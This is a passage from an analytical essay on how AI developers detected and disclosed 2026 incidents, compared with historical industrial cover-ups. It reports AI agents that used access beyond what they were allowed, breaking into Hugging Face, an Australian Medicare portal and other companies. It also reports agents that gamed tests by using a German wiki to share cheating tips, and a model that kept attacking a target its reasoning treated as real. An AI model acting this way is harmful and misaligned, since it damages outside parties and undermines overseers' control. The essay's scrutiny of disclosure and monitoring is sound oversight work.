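| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July of the attack, 21 July of OpenAI's part in it | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | The Australian government |
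| OpenAI: German wiki | May to June | OpenAI did not say | Not established | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| Anthropic: three break-ins | April onwards | 23 to 24 July | 27 July, for the two it could reach | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: a fourth break-in | January | August or soon after | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: lesser actions on real websites | At least one in July | By early October | By 9 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
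| Meta: one company | By August | By August | Not established | August | Not established |
| Google: three companies | By September | By September | Not established | September | Google, reportedly after a newspaper's inquiry |

Four of the cases have dates firm enough to separate the delay in detecting the incident from the delay in notifying others. The Medicare dates are in Australian eastern time.

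| Case | Time undetected | Time known before the affected party heard | Time known before the developer or a government told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9 days | Less than a day | 1 day |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 43 days |
| Anthropic: three break-ins | About 3 months for the earliest | 3 days | 6 days |
| Anthropic: a fourth break-in | About 7 months | At most 39 days | At most 39 days |

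Anthropic took a long time to notice its July cases but reported them quickly once it had. OpenAI promptly told Hugging Face, which had already caught the intruders, but was slow to tell Australia, which was unaware.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had reported the matter to law enforcement. The company thought the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a freely downloadable model with none. The agents came from OpenAI's own tests, and a research model available only inside OpenAI drove most of the attack. Other companies reading the announcement had the wrong kind of attacker in mind until OpenAI came forward.

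OpenAI also seems not to have known at first that its own agents were responsible. In its later technical report, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates that contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI. Staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had collected, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some because its attacker had used them. The two companies then realised they were investigating the same incident.

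OpenAI told the public the next day. Tom's Hardware counted ten days between the break-in and OpenAI's admission to Hugging Face, but by OpenAI's own dates it was nine. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI's request on 20 July supports his view, because a company that knew its agents were responsible would have had little reason to ask the victim for help in cancelling the stolen logins.

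OpenAI did not stop the agents earlier despite three warnings. In late May, one team saw them reaching the internet without permission. Staff then let a test continue after an alert on 27 June. The third warning came late on 4 July, when the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service. The next day, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline, tightened some controls and reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet again a day later.

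The responders in July clearly understood that something serious had gone wrong. But if OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of the agents' messages, as the company says, this warning belongs on the second step of the scale with the other two. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

### How OpenAI's account grew

OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July and labelled the findings preliminary. It described the test environment as "highly isolated" and said its own security team had discovered the activity. Together, these statements made OpenAI look better than the later timeline does, though neither was simply false. The post left out the three warnings and did not say that OpenAI had recognised its own part in the attack only while talking to Hugging Face.

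On 28 July OpenAI added that its agents had also got into accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and into "a few accounts" during other tests. It also said that the more capable of the two models, which it had first called "pre-release", was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Fortune (2026) noted that this update was seven bullet points long, while Hugging Face published a 23-page report at about the same time. By its Black Hat talk on 5 August, OpenAI was describing the events of May and the outage of early July. The technical report added that on 26 May agents had used other people's Hugging Face logins to set up pages on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this to the July attack.

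The July post looks more like an incomplete early account than a deliberately narrowed one. It left out the outage, which some OpenAI staff certainly knew about, since they had dealt with it sixteen days earlier. The omission mattered because readers would have judged the break-in differently had they known that agents had already taken over an internal system that month. But OpenAI published the post a day after making the connection, and filled in most of the gaps itself about two weeks later. A message showing that someone had cut the outage from the draft would change this conclusion.

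### Anthropic corrects itself

Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's announcement. Nobody had noticed its earliest break-in for about three months, so on the evidence so far, the July cases rank lowest on the scale, as undetected harm. The dates the company gave have proved largely accurate, but its explanation has not.

In July, Anthropic judged the three incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and alignment is how far a model behaves as its developers intend. The models had been told in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them online. Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real companies, believing they were part of the exercise. It said it felt "cautious optimism", partly because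 the newest of the three models had stopped when it realised its target was real.

By 31 August Anthropic was describing an operational failure and two alignment problems. On 9 September it called the models' behaviour misaligned and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

The change rested on experiments in which researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, from various points in the original record and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the target was real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. This suggests that believing the target was fake was not the model's only reason for attacking it. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic's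 explanation is that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue with the task.

When researchers re-ran the newest model from shortly before the point where it had stopped attacking in the real incident, it carried on in most of the re-runs. Its stopping had been one of the reasons for optimism in July, but it may have been luck.

The July analysts too readily accepted the model's account of itself, and software can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested a new monitoring tool that reads a model's reasoning after the fact. The tool missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on the model's reasoning. A developer that relies on such tools could therefore miss an incident even with a full record of it.

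The July post disclosed much of the evidence of misaligned behaviour, so it is hard to call it a cover-up. It quoted Mythos 5's remark that publishing malicious software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and described how far the model had gone to do it anyway. But Anthropic had a motive to prefer the milder reading. One of the differences the post listed between Anthropic's incidents and OpenAI's was that Anthropic's were mainly operational.

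One change concerned the harm. In July Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.7 had extracted login details and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. According to the September post, the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July post did not mention the deletion, which is a different kind of damage from reading records. Placing the July post on the fifth step, a narrowed or misleading version, would require proof that the people who wrote it already knew about the deletion.

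### The incident the first search missed

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs. To save time, the company had AI agents choose which runs to examine, and the agents overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found the transcripts of those runs in August while collecting material for METR's independent investigation, and one transcript recorded a break-in from January.

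Anthropic's post of 31 August covered the three incidents disclosed in July and a separate one that the UK AI Security Institute had reported from its own testing, but it did not mention the January break-in. In its September post, Anthropic dates the discovery of the missing transcripts to August but does not give the day when anyone found the break-in among them. It may therefore have known about the break-in for anywhere from a few days to more than a month before publishing. Either way, it told the affected parties and the public without any outsider forcing it to.

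Anthropic says haste partly caused both of the main faults in the July disclosure, the missed incident and the overconfident explanation. This is a real drawback of reporting quickly, but it mostly hurt Anthropic's reputation. The companies whose systems Claude had entered needed to know which system it had got into and when, rather than why, and Anthropic could tell them that on 27 July.

### Lesser incidents, and two other developers

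On 9 October Anthropic reported another group of unintended actions, which it considered much less serious than the break-ins. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and accessed data that should have required a token or a fee. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a website run by the Philadelphia police. The tip was marked as spam. In October, the Business Times article *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". That figure covers both the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it took to tell the police. If Anthropic was unaware of the tip for most of the two months, this is the same weakness as in the break-ins, and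 the case belongs on the first step. If it noticed within days and then waited, the case belongs on the fourth step, delay in telling. The police had reason to complain in either case, since a false tip can waste detectives' time.

Two other large developers had similar incidents. CNN reported in August, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, that Meta had confirmed a break-in by one of its models. In September, The Indian Express reported Google's case in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Google reportedly disclosed the incident only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

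That detail makes Google look worse than Anthropic, but it's weak evidence of concealment. A reporter's question can force a company to reveal something it meant to keep quiet, or it can prompt the company to release an announcement it had already written a day early. The case would belong on at least the fourth step if Google had known for months and told none of the three companies, but on the first if Google had found the break-ins that week.

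### Medicare: 54 days unnoticed, 29 days untold

Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website operated by Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what happened next through almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

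OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. It came to light in a review of "billions" of training and test runs, which OpenAI began because of the Hugging Face attack. The company emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September. The agency had therefore been unaware of the intrusion for 83 days:

- for up to 54 days, OpenAI had not noticed it either;
- for at least 29 days, OpenAI knew and had not told the agency.

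Many reports give a total of 84 days, which is one day too many because it mixes two calendars. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, dated the breach to 18 June, which was the date in California, where OpenAI is based, when the agent got in. But he used the Australian date for the email, which OpenAI sent on 9 September California time. The error does not affect the 29 days of silence.

OpenAI's 29-day delay in telling Services Australia was unusual, though the 54 days it took to find the break-in were not, since Anthropic took longer to find its own. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the weakness the agent had used was real, so the website had presumably been open to anyone else who found it while OpenAI prepared its account. A short message on 12 August would have let the agency fix it a month earlier.

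OpenAI's email to the agency was fairly open. It explained what the model had been able to read and do, and said OpenAI had found no sign that the model had seen patient records, personal information or passwords. OpenAI also offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), staff checked that inbox once a day. Nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours.

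The Australian government was also slow. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived, and Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported the government's announcement on 24 September. The released messages show that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Australians waited 97 days to learn of the intrusion, and their government was responsible for the last 14 days of that delay.

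### OpenAI's apology and Australia's reply

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, the company apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response. By then it had identified more than one affected body, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk. On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before Australian lawmakers. The company conceded that day that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

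The explanation is believable but does not justify the delay, because OpenAI had shown it could warn others before it had all the facts. In July it told Hugging Face about its agents' involvement on the day it made the connection, with most of the investigation still ahead. It had also reported a software flaw to the maker within about a day of finding the damage.

Albanese called the breach "unacceptable" and complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the late notice (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). He also described the incident in a speech at the United Nations. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) covers his criticism of the delay. The government set up its own taskforce and ordered a rapid review. It now has another argument for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027.

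The Medicare case is the clearest example of the fourth step in the 2026 record. OpenAI understood what had happened and knew whom to tell, but waited about a month without a good reason. It is less clear that anyone meant to hide the breach. OpenAI reported it before any outsider had discovered it, and companies trying to conceal an incident do not normally offer the victim evidence.

Two facts are weak evidence for the opposite view. Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister when the news broke, said he had met Altman earlier in September and that Altman had not mentioned the breach. Altman's silence would be damning if he knew about the breach, but a record the security team made in August does not show that he did. The email also went out only five days after Reuters revealed another incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. The publicity may have led the company to send the email sooner,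 but the timing would have been the same if an investigation had happened to finish that week.

### The German wiki and the allegation of pressure

The incident Reuters revealed is the only one that insiders say OpenAI deliberately kept quiet about. In May and June, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming website, as a message board to swap tips on cheating in their tests. In *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that outside researchers found more than 15,000 edits, which had gone unnoticed until late August.

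A wiki normally keeps a public history of its edits, so outsiders could reconstruct the events without OpenAI's logs. They might never have learned of the same behaviour on a private server.

On 4 September, the day Reuters published the story, OpenAI said it was investigating, according to *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* (Bonifacic, 2026). But unnamed employees had told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but did not say what it had known about the wiki or when it had found out. The company said the incident was similar to misalignment cases it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such things.

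In Nolan's account, OpenAI's denial does not answer the allegation, because the employees complained about executives and the denial concerned lawyers. The company could have settled much of the dispute by publishing the date it first recorded the incident internally, as the Australian documents later did for Medicare. However, the employees were anonymous, and "pressure to keep quiet" could mean anything from a threat to an ordinary reminder not to discuss an unfinished investigation.

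OpenAI's argument that the incident resembled earlier ones is partly persuasive. The agents had also used an internal service as a message board, and the company had described that publicly by early August. If staff classed the wiki as another example, they may honestly have thought they had nothing new to report. But the wiki, unlike the internal service, did not belong to OpenAI. Its owner had an interest in knowing who had made 15,000 edits to it, even if the behaviour looked familiar to OpenAI's researchers.

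OpenAI also passed up a chance to disclose the wiki. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to ask whether the company knew of any similar cases. Ryan says it refused to answer. A refusal is not a false denial, so it does not put the case on the sixth step. On 28 July, OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe or as large in scale as the Hugging Face attack. That statement does not put the case on the sixth step either. It could be true even if whoever wrote it already knew about the wiki, because posting on a neglected website is less serious than breaking into a company's servers.

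If the employees are right, the case belongs on the fourth step, and with worse intent than the Medicare delay, because someone would have chosen to stay silent and asked others to do the same. If they are wrong and OpenAI learned of the wiki from the researchers or from Reuters, it was undetected harm. The date of OpenAI's report on the wiki to the European Commission could narrow this down. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent the report, but would not say when it had arrived. If it arrived before 4 September, OpenAI had told a regulator about the incident but left the public to find out from Reuters. If it arrived later, the case that OpenAI knew earlier rests on the unnamed employees and on circumstantial evidence that Reuters gathered.

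## What pushes AI developers towards silence or disclosure

Asbestos producers could count on decades of delay, but the AI incidents of 2026 came to light within months. At the discount rate used earlier, a month's delay reduces the present value of a bill by only about 0.4 per cent, so such short delays save an AI developer little. If an incident would cost three times as much when exposed after being hidden, as in the earlier examples, hiding it saves money only when the chance of exposure is below about one in three.

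### What disclosure costs a developer

AI developers can stop the hazard fairly easily. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which may slow some research but doesn't require new equipment such as an incinerator. Disclosure can hurt a developer more, because rivals, plaintiffs and governments can all use what it publishes.

An honest account of what an agent did may show competitors how a company trains and tests its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason may well be genuine, but nobody can check it without seeing the missing text.

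A company that explains its own failure in a detailed blog post also helps anyone who wants to sue, because it saves their lawyers much of the work of obtaining internal papers. The victims of DuPont and Johns-Manville needed years of litigation to get such papers.

A planned share offering gives a developer reasons both to hide an incident and to disclose it. Investors may pay less for a company whose software has broken into a government website. But American law lets investors sue over a prospectus that leaves out an important fact, so omitting an incident that was merely embarrassing becomes a legal risk once the shares are on sale. Developers are therefore tempted to hold the news until a convenient date. The formula doesn't account for this because it gives the cost of disclosure, D, a single value, when that cost can be far higher in one month than in the next.

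Governments may respond with new rules. The Medicare breach gave Australia's prime minister an argument for his AI safety law. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that METR's findings at Anthropic led some people in the field to call for regulation of AI that builds more powerful AI. Anthropic had let METR in voluntarily, and a more secretive competitor would have avoided that attention.

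Critics of the industry often argue the opposite, that alarming reports are free advertising, because a model that can break into a real company must be powerful and these companies sell powerful models. If the critics are right, D could be negative for a dramatic incident. Their argument is plausible for the break-ins, but not for a false tip that ended up in a police force's spam folder.

The publicity explanation also fits badly with what Anthropic published in August, when it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR calculated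 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A company seeking publicity would probably not have chosen the less impressive wording.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then. The public wording left out a doubt that Anthropic had written down, which brings it close to the fifth step of the scale, a narrowed version. The example is mild because the central estimate was below two, but only someone who had read both versions could have spotted the difference.

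### The chance of exposure

Hugging Face kept its own logs, which made the attack on it almost impossible to conceal. It used them to reconstruct about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It published its technical report on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found Hugging Face's report noticeably more technical, with code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's 37-page report contained no code and omitted the prompt its researchers had used.

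Few victims are that well equipped, as the Medicare breach showed. When agents stay on the developer's own servers, outsiders see no sign of what they do. Only OpenAI's staff could have known that agents had knocked out one of its internal services in early July.

The formula predicts silence about an event like that outage, yet OpenAI described it publicly a month later. By then the company had admitted the Hugging Face attack and invited outside investigators. Perhaps its staff thought people ought to know. But leaving out the outage, which would have been safe on 6 July, had become risky by August, when several groups were reconstructing the events of the same weeks.

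When one company discloses a failure, the others are more likely to be exposed, and the next company to confess no longer has to explain an unfamiliar kind of failure. Anthropic, Meta and Google made their admissions after OpenAI's announcement, as the model predicts, but the pattern would look the same if honest companies had merely learned from the announcement what to search for.

### Reputation and the penalty for hiding

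AI developers often do business with the organisations their agents might break into. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, and governments buy AI services. Companies tend to lose more by mistreating business partners than by harming strangers, so an AI developer caught hiding a break-in from a customer should expect a larger penalty than DuPont faced over the contamination of its neighbours' water.

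A developer with a reputation for safety has more to lose both from disclosing an incident and from hiding one. Anthropic presents itself as the careful company, so every incident it admits undercuts what it tells customers, and being caught hiding one would undercut it far more. Competition over such a reputation can also push developers towards openness. In September Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, recounts that Sam Altman then promised the same at OpenAI. However, such a promise is easy to match at first, and the terms OpenAI announced two months later were much more restrictive.

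### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR to examine the Hugging Face attack. METR sent two staff members and hired a third investigator from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

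OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The company said it chose 26 June because that was when a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal services. Under their terms, the investigators could not check whether that was the first time.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, which concerned the models, their instructions, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI added the last one. The terms excluded:

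- the agents' behaviour in training since May;
- what they did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July;
- whether they had used the same message board to attack anyone else;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs were any good.

None of the seven questions covered what OpenAI's staff had known, or when. The investigators could therefore explain in detail why agents had attacked Hugging Face, but had no mandate to judge whether the company had ignored its warnings. OpenAI was not solely responsible for this gap. METR studies how models behave, and on 28 July it had itself proposed questions similar to six of the seven, though its full proposal was much wider.

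| What METR proposed in July | What it got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research prototype that drove most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, nearly all from one week |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
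| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR had accepted in July that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. OpenAI also explained why the prototype was missing, saying it had shut the model down, encrypted it and blocked its own researchers from accessing it too.

For the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. Their second draft noted that this selection might be incomplete. OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, found with a much simpler search. The investigators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript, which satisfied them that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. OpenAI deserves credit for its response, but it could have refused,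 and the published report would have relied on the transcripts the company had first chosen.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable. The agents ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of the model, which OpenAI provided free. METR took no payment.

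OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It limited direct quotes from the agents' private reasoning to 30, while the investigators' confidential report to the company had contained more than 100. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. They wrote that, apart from the gaps marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

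METR depends on good relations with AI companies. In a footnote, the investigators acknowledged that they "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. They said this affected their judgement calls on drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. An evaluator that can work only when companies invite it has a reason to soften its criticism, even if no company asks it to.

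### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on things a test of the finished model does not measure, such as whether the company's monitors cover everything and how its staff respond to a warning. The argument is sound, although Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, had an interest in the conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator.

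Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Anthropic said it could not publish everything itself, because some information would help malicious users and some was commercially sensitive. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that six METR staff moved into Anthropic and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted.

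The public does not always see more when a developer loses its veto over publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic block publication or cut any passage. Anthropic cut nothing, but they had read only the company's internal risk report. The METR team that studied research speed saw far more, and lost most of its best evidence to redaction. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), that team had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. It accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. Readers got its main conclusions, a notice about the redactions and a table of the important evidence it could and could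 not discuss.

OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of AI models). They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The assessors' terms differ a good deal, and two assessors have described theirs in detail.

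| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
| What it will examine | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception |
| What OpenAI can keep back | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and every result about internal-only models |
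| What the assessor can reveal about these limits | How redactions affect its conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm what staff said | What access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would matter a great deal if an attack like July's happened again, since an internal-only model drove most of that one. If Transluce found the same tendency in another such model, it could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of OpenAI's board, but not Hugging Face. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* openly acknowledges this restriction and says the access does not compare with an employee's. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends. The committee will receive the full, unredacted report, and Transluce can take a dispute to it directly.

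METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz says this arrangement looks much like contract work.

OpenAI presented the programme as a way to meet a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks it may well satisfy that promise, but not the one Altman made in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages would show what staff had noticed and whom they had told. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it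 expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

None of the published tasks includes checking how quickly OpenAI tells its victims. Apollo Research has the closest task, which is to look for cases in which models tried to subvert their developers during internal use. An assessor who found another breach like the Medicare one in the logs might not be able to say how long it had been there.

### What staff can say, and to whom

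On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI said the three had repeatedly broken its rules on sensitive information. The article also reports that Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and said the company told him, only verbally, that it had dismissed him for the way he did it.

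The third, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and then failed to remove it when she asked. All three denied leaking to the press. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

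OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. An AI developer needs to protect its secrets, and an employee can be both a sincere critic and careless with documents. But the dismissals could discourage others from speaking whatever the reason for them, and the three wrote that colleagues were now afraid to. Suppose 200 people know about an incident and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a year. There is then about an 87 per cent chance that at least one of them will. If fear cuts each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, the overall chance falls to 18 per cent, about the same as if only 20 people knew and none were afraid.

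California's frontier AI law, SB 53, bars developers from punishing staff who assess or manage serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with power to act, but the law does not protect disclosures to METR or a newspaper in the same way. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so an intrusion like the one at Medicare would not qualify. Other whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but keeping quiet about an incident is not always illegal.

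Anonymous staff have supplied some of the most serious claims about earlier incidents. OpenAI employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the German wiki, but no document has confirmed their account. Several OpenAI researchers told METR's investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. That claim is better supported, because OpenAI itself had described such behaviour at a conference.

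METR could print what those researchers said. Under its own terms, Apollo Research could publish a similar remark only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives the company a say over the kind of evidence most likely to show that somebody knew. If employees who are not on OpenAI's approved list contact Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation, so few people would report an executive that way.

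In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. The report is evidence of employees' fears, not of a hidden incident. It suggests that the companies cannot rely on employees to stay silent, because insiders were still willing to speak to Axios less than two months after the OpenAI dismissals. However, some of those insiders may have worked at Anthropic, where nobody had just been dismissed.

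### How far the older cases fit

AI developers are most like the producers in the older cases in controlling the records that outsiders are meant to check. In 1925 even the companies' own medical committee lacked DuPont's figures for Deepwater. A century later, METR's investigators began with transcripts that OpenAI had selected and had no direct access to its systems.

The brief at OpenAI left out how the company had handled its warnings, much as the brief for the Surgeon General's experts on leaded petrol had left out the factories where men had died. Readers of a report with such a narrow brief may think that someone has examined the whole affair, even if every question in the brief was answered honestly.

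Anthropic and OpenAI can remove information from evaluators' reports, as the asbestos companies could at Saranac. Unlike those companies, they do not own the findings, and the evaluators can say that something is missing. METR puts a statement about redactions at the top of its reports, a warning that readers of the Saranac paper did not have. This is a large improvement, but a reader who knows that most of the best evidence is missing still cannot weigh that evidence.

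The comparison fails in several other respects. Most of the people harmed in 2026 were outsiders, and some had logs, lawyers and an audience of their own, all of which Bayway workers lacked. The longest delay before detection so far is about seven months, compared with nearly ten years for the liver cancers at Goodrich. Nobody is known to have died in the AI incidents. Developers also reported several incidents that their victims had missed, and had shared information about such behaviour before the summer. By May, with help from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

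AI developers have had less to hide than the chemical companies did, so their disclosures don't show that they are more honest. An intrusion that exposes some health statistics leads to an apology and some awkward meetings for the company, while the asbestos producers were protecting the product their business depended on. DuPont told NIOSH about chloroprene in 1974 but kept quiet about PFOA in 1981, so a company's disclosure of one hazard is weak evidence that it will disclose the next. A harder test would come if a developer found a problem that forced it to withdraw its best-selling model, and no victim had yet noticed anything.

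## What AI developers must report

American law did not clearly require AI developers to report any of the 2026 break-ins. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. Google did not clearly miss any reporting deadline by waiting.

Some general disclosure rules apply to AI companies as well as other businesses. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the main ones. A company listed on the stock market must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 US states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose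 it if no data leaked and no customer or investor was harmed.

Three American states and the European Union have gone further, with laws written for AI developers.

| | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same definition | 72 hours from concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one has happened | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
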